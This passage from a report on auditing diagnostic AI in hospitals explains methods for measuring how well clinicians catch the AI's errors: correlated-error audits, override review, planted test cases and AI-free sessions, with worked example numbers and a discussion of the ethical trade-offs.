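3. The hospital runs a locked version of the AI, one that the developer can't change during the audit, on the same information.
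4. Reviewers score both answers and sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the AI wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong.
5. The hospital reports the counts separately for different kinds of patients, with the double-fault rate and a measure of correlation.
6. It repeats the audit with clinicians who can see the AI's answers.

Only the last step gives the catch rate, because the four-way count doesn't measure whether clinicians keep a correct diagnosis after seeing an incorrect one from the AI.

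The hospital needs both measures in step 5 because the correlation can look reassuringly small. In Amoei and colleagues' invented audit of 1,000 cases, the correlation between the clinicians' errors and the AI's works out to about 0.10, yet they are wrong together 2.1 times as often as expected by chance.

As an example threshold, they suggest rejecting an AI if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times what independent errors would produce. Serious harms should have a stricter limit. If the plausible range for the rate includes the threshold, the hospital has too little data and must add cases or restrict the AI to the kinds of patient for whom the results are clear.

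Meeting this standard requires a great many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest at least 1,000, because a serious harm that affects 1% of patients would turn up about ten times. But at the error rates in their example, a clinician and an AI with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits. By a rough calculation, they would pass only if they shared no more than two errors, and chance alone would produce about seven. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60% of the time.

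An audit of unusual cases alone could be smaller, because errors are more common in them. Suppose the AI is wrong about 30% of unusual cases and the clinicians about 40%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 12% of these cases, and the clinicians would have about a 60% chance of passing an audit of roughly 1,000 of them. If one patient in ten had an unusual presentation, the hospital would have to review 10,000 patients to find that many.

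Most of the work is establishing the right diagnoses. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every one of 20,000 cases, they would need about 6,700 hours, or four years of one person's full-time work. A hospital could avoid much of this work by using past patients whose diagnosis later tests confirmed. But that would leave out patients whose illness nobody ever identified, and their cases are probably unusual more often.

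Using past cases also avoids an ethical problem. If the hospital runs the AI silently on current patients, the AI may identify a heart attack that the physician has missed, and nobody treating the patient will see the result. Showing the physician the AI's answer as soon as they have recorded their own diagnosis would solve this and still preserve the unaided diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues recommend that order for routine work too, so a hospital that adopts it will already have most of the data for later audits.

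They also advise hospitals to secure the right to test the AI and see its logs before buying it, to name people who can pause it, and to repeat the audit after any major new version. The full audit is still a proposal, and repeating it will be hardest where the developer updates the AI often.

### Reviewing overrides

Reviewing overrides takes less work, because the hospital looks only at cases where the clinician's final diagnosis differed from the AI's. Reviewers establish the right diagnosis from later tests, a second scan or the course of the illness. They then record whether the clinician caught an error, rejected a right answer, or replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

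This review misses every wrong answer that the clinician accepted. In an invented hospital, an AI helps to diagnose 20,000 patients a year and is wrong about 3% of them, or 600. Clinicians catch half of those errors and wrongly overrule 2% of the AI's right answers. The table shows what a reviewer would see in that year and in two later years that went differently. The table leaves out overrides that replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

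| | AI errors | Errors caught | Right answers overruled | Total overrides | Overrides that were right | Errors nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 300 | 388 | 688 | 44% | 300 |
| Clinicians catch only 35% of errors | 600 | 210 | 388 | 598 | 35% | 390 |
| The AI improves and is wrong about only 2.1% | 420 | 210 | 392 | 602 | 35% | 210 |

The reviewer can see almost no difference between the last two rows. In one, the clinicians have got worse and 390 patients are left with a wrong diagnosis, while in the other the AI has got better and 210 patients are.

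To tell these apart, the hospital has to check some of the diagnoses on which the clinician and the AI agreed. At the starting point, about 1.6% of the accepted answers are wrong, so finding 50 wrong answers would take about 3,200 checks. If a tenth of the wrong answers are in unusual cases, finding one of those would take about 640 checks.

A targeted search is more efficient. An emergency department could look for patients who were diagnosed with a stomach problem, went home, and returned with a heart attack within 30 days. This search would find only those who came back to the same hospital.

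Some harms are also discovered late. A cancer that a radiologist and an AI both miss may not be found for two years. If the hospital keeps its logs for only the six months that EU law requires, it may by then no longer know what the AI's output was.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have tried part of this on a large scale, using follow-up scans to judge radiologists' overrides. The main ethical risk is that managers will use the results against individuals. Radiologists who expect to have to justify every override may stop overruling the AI, and the review would then weaken the safeguard it was meant to measure. Hospitals can reduce that risk by keeping the reviews separate from disciplinary procedures and by also examining cases where clinicians accepted the AI's answer.

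### How long it takes to detect a decline

Suppose 60 of the 600 errors the AI makes each year at the invented hospital are in unusual cases, which matter most here. Suppose also that the share of these errors clinicians catch falls from 50% to 35%. The hospital needs about 167 of these errors from before the fall and 167 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

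| Source of the errors | Errors per year | Time to collect 167 |
|---|---|---|
| All the AI's errors | 600 | 3 months |
| Errors in unusual cases | 60 | 2 years 9 months |
| Errors in unusual cases, if the hospital learns the right diagnosis in only half | 30 | 5 years 7 months |
| Ten planted errors a week in unusual cases | 520 | 4 months |

Waiting for enough real errors in unusual cases would take nearly three years for each period being compared. In that time, the developer would probably replace the AI and some clinicians would leave, so the periods would no longer be comparable. Patients would also continue to rely on the weaker check while the hospital gathered evidence.

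Pooling all the errors takes only three months, but it can hide a decline on unusual cases. If the catch rate on those cases fell to 35% and the rate on typical cases stayed at 50%, the overall rate would fall only from 50% to 48.5%, and the hospital would almost certainly attribute such a small change to chance. This is hidden stratification again, but in the clinicians' average performance instead of the AI's.

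### Planted errors

Alternatively, the hospital can create chances for clinicians to catch errors. It collects past cases with confirmed diagnoses, pairs each with a wrong or missing AI output, and mixes them into clinicians' ordinary work. The software records each clinician's answer, keeps it out of real patients' records, and afterward tells the clinician that the case was a test.

If ten clinicians at the invented hospital each received one planted error a week, the hospital would have 167 results in about 17 weeks. The planted cases would add less than 3% to the clinicians' workload. The hospital would need somewhat more than 167 results, because several answers from one person are less informative than the same number from different people.

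These numbers can show whether the group is getting worse, but they are too small to rank individuals. A clinician with a true catch rate of 50% would catch between 5 and 12 of 17 planted errors about 95% of the time, so a hospital that disciplined someone for catching only six would often be punishing them for bad luck.

The best errors to plant are ones the AI has actually made. These come with the explanation and confidence score that a clinician would see in practice, unlike the ratings that Pesapane and colleagues altered by hand. The planted errors should include missing alerts as well as wrong diagnoses, since both can mislead clinicians. A hospital with too few unusual cases could share a collection with others that use the same AI.

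Researchers have planted errors in many experiments, including those by Dratsch and colleagues on mammograms and Hedman and colleagues on eardrums. The participants knew they were in a study, and no patient's care depended on their answers. Planting errors in routine work would measure how clinicians behave on an ordinary busy day, but it raises more serious ethical problems.

A hospital should never show a clinician a false AI output for a patient awaiting diagnosis, since the clinician might believe it. Even a past case can do harm if it delays the next real patient or if someone acts on it, for example by calling in a patient who went home years ago. Planting errors also involves deceiving staff. The hospital can make this fairer by telling clinicians in advance that test cases will appear, but not which ones. The warning may make them more suspicious of the AI than usual, so the measured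 catch rate could be too high. If the extra suspicion lasted, clinicians would catch some real errors too, but they might also reject more correct answers. The hospital should therefore plant some cases with correct AI answers and count how often clinicians reject them.

Planted cases suit scans much better than bedside diagnosis, because a radiologist can't easily tell an old X-ray from a new one. An emergency department can't repeat a past patient's visit in the same way. Hospitals could use actors or simulated patients, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with a language model, but the physician would know it was a test.

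### AI-free sessions

In an AI-free session, clinicians work without the AI for a set period or on a set of stored cases, and the hospital measures their performance. The sessions also give clinicians practice. Sánchez concludes that hospitals shouldn't assume that an accurate AI is beneficial, and should measure clinicians' performance both with and without it.

Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 doctors in ten countries who perform lung procedures. Of these, 84% saw a need for AI-free training sessions, 78% considered it important to monitor performance after AI is introduced, and 70% supported formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures without AI. Only 38% had known of automation bias before the questionnaire defined it, which suggests that doctors will need training to reach the awareness of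 this bias that EU law calls for.

The survey measured doctors' opinions rather than their skill. Marchi and Corbetta invited the doctors through professional networks, and AI is still uncommon in the doctors' field, so the results don't show that AI-free sessions preserve skill. Studies of colonoscopy do show that measuring skill is practical. Budzyń and colleagues could detect the fall in Poland only because the doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI.

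If the AI is useful, turning it off means worse care for patients. Based on the gain that Dominitz and colleagues found in American veterans' hospitals, doctors would find adenomas in about 49 fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Testing clinicians on stored cases avoids this problem and is the only realistic way to test rare presentations, but it takes clinicians away from patients and can't reproduce a physical examination. If a hospital holds sessions with live patients, it could run the AI in the background and show its marks once the doctor has finished looking. In colonoscopy, the marks would have to appear before the doctor withdrew the camera.

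AI-free sessions can't replace planted errors, because a clinician may know the right answer and still give it up when the AI disagrees. Using both can show why a catch rate has fallen. Suppose clinicians working alone would correctly diagnose 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong. After seeing the AI's wrong answer, they keep 60% of their right answers and correct 10% of their wrong ones, so they catch 50% of the AI's errors. That rate would fall to 35% if their unaided accuracy dropped to 50%, or if their accuracy stayed at 80% but they kept only about 41% of their right answers.

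Planting errors in the AI's output would give the same result whether clinicians have lost the skill to catch them or still have it but defer to the AI. A session without the AI on the same kinds of case would distinguish the two problems, which have different remedies. Clinicians who have lost the skill need practice on unusual cases with confirmed diagnoses, while those who defer would probably gain more from recording their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.
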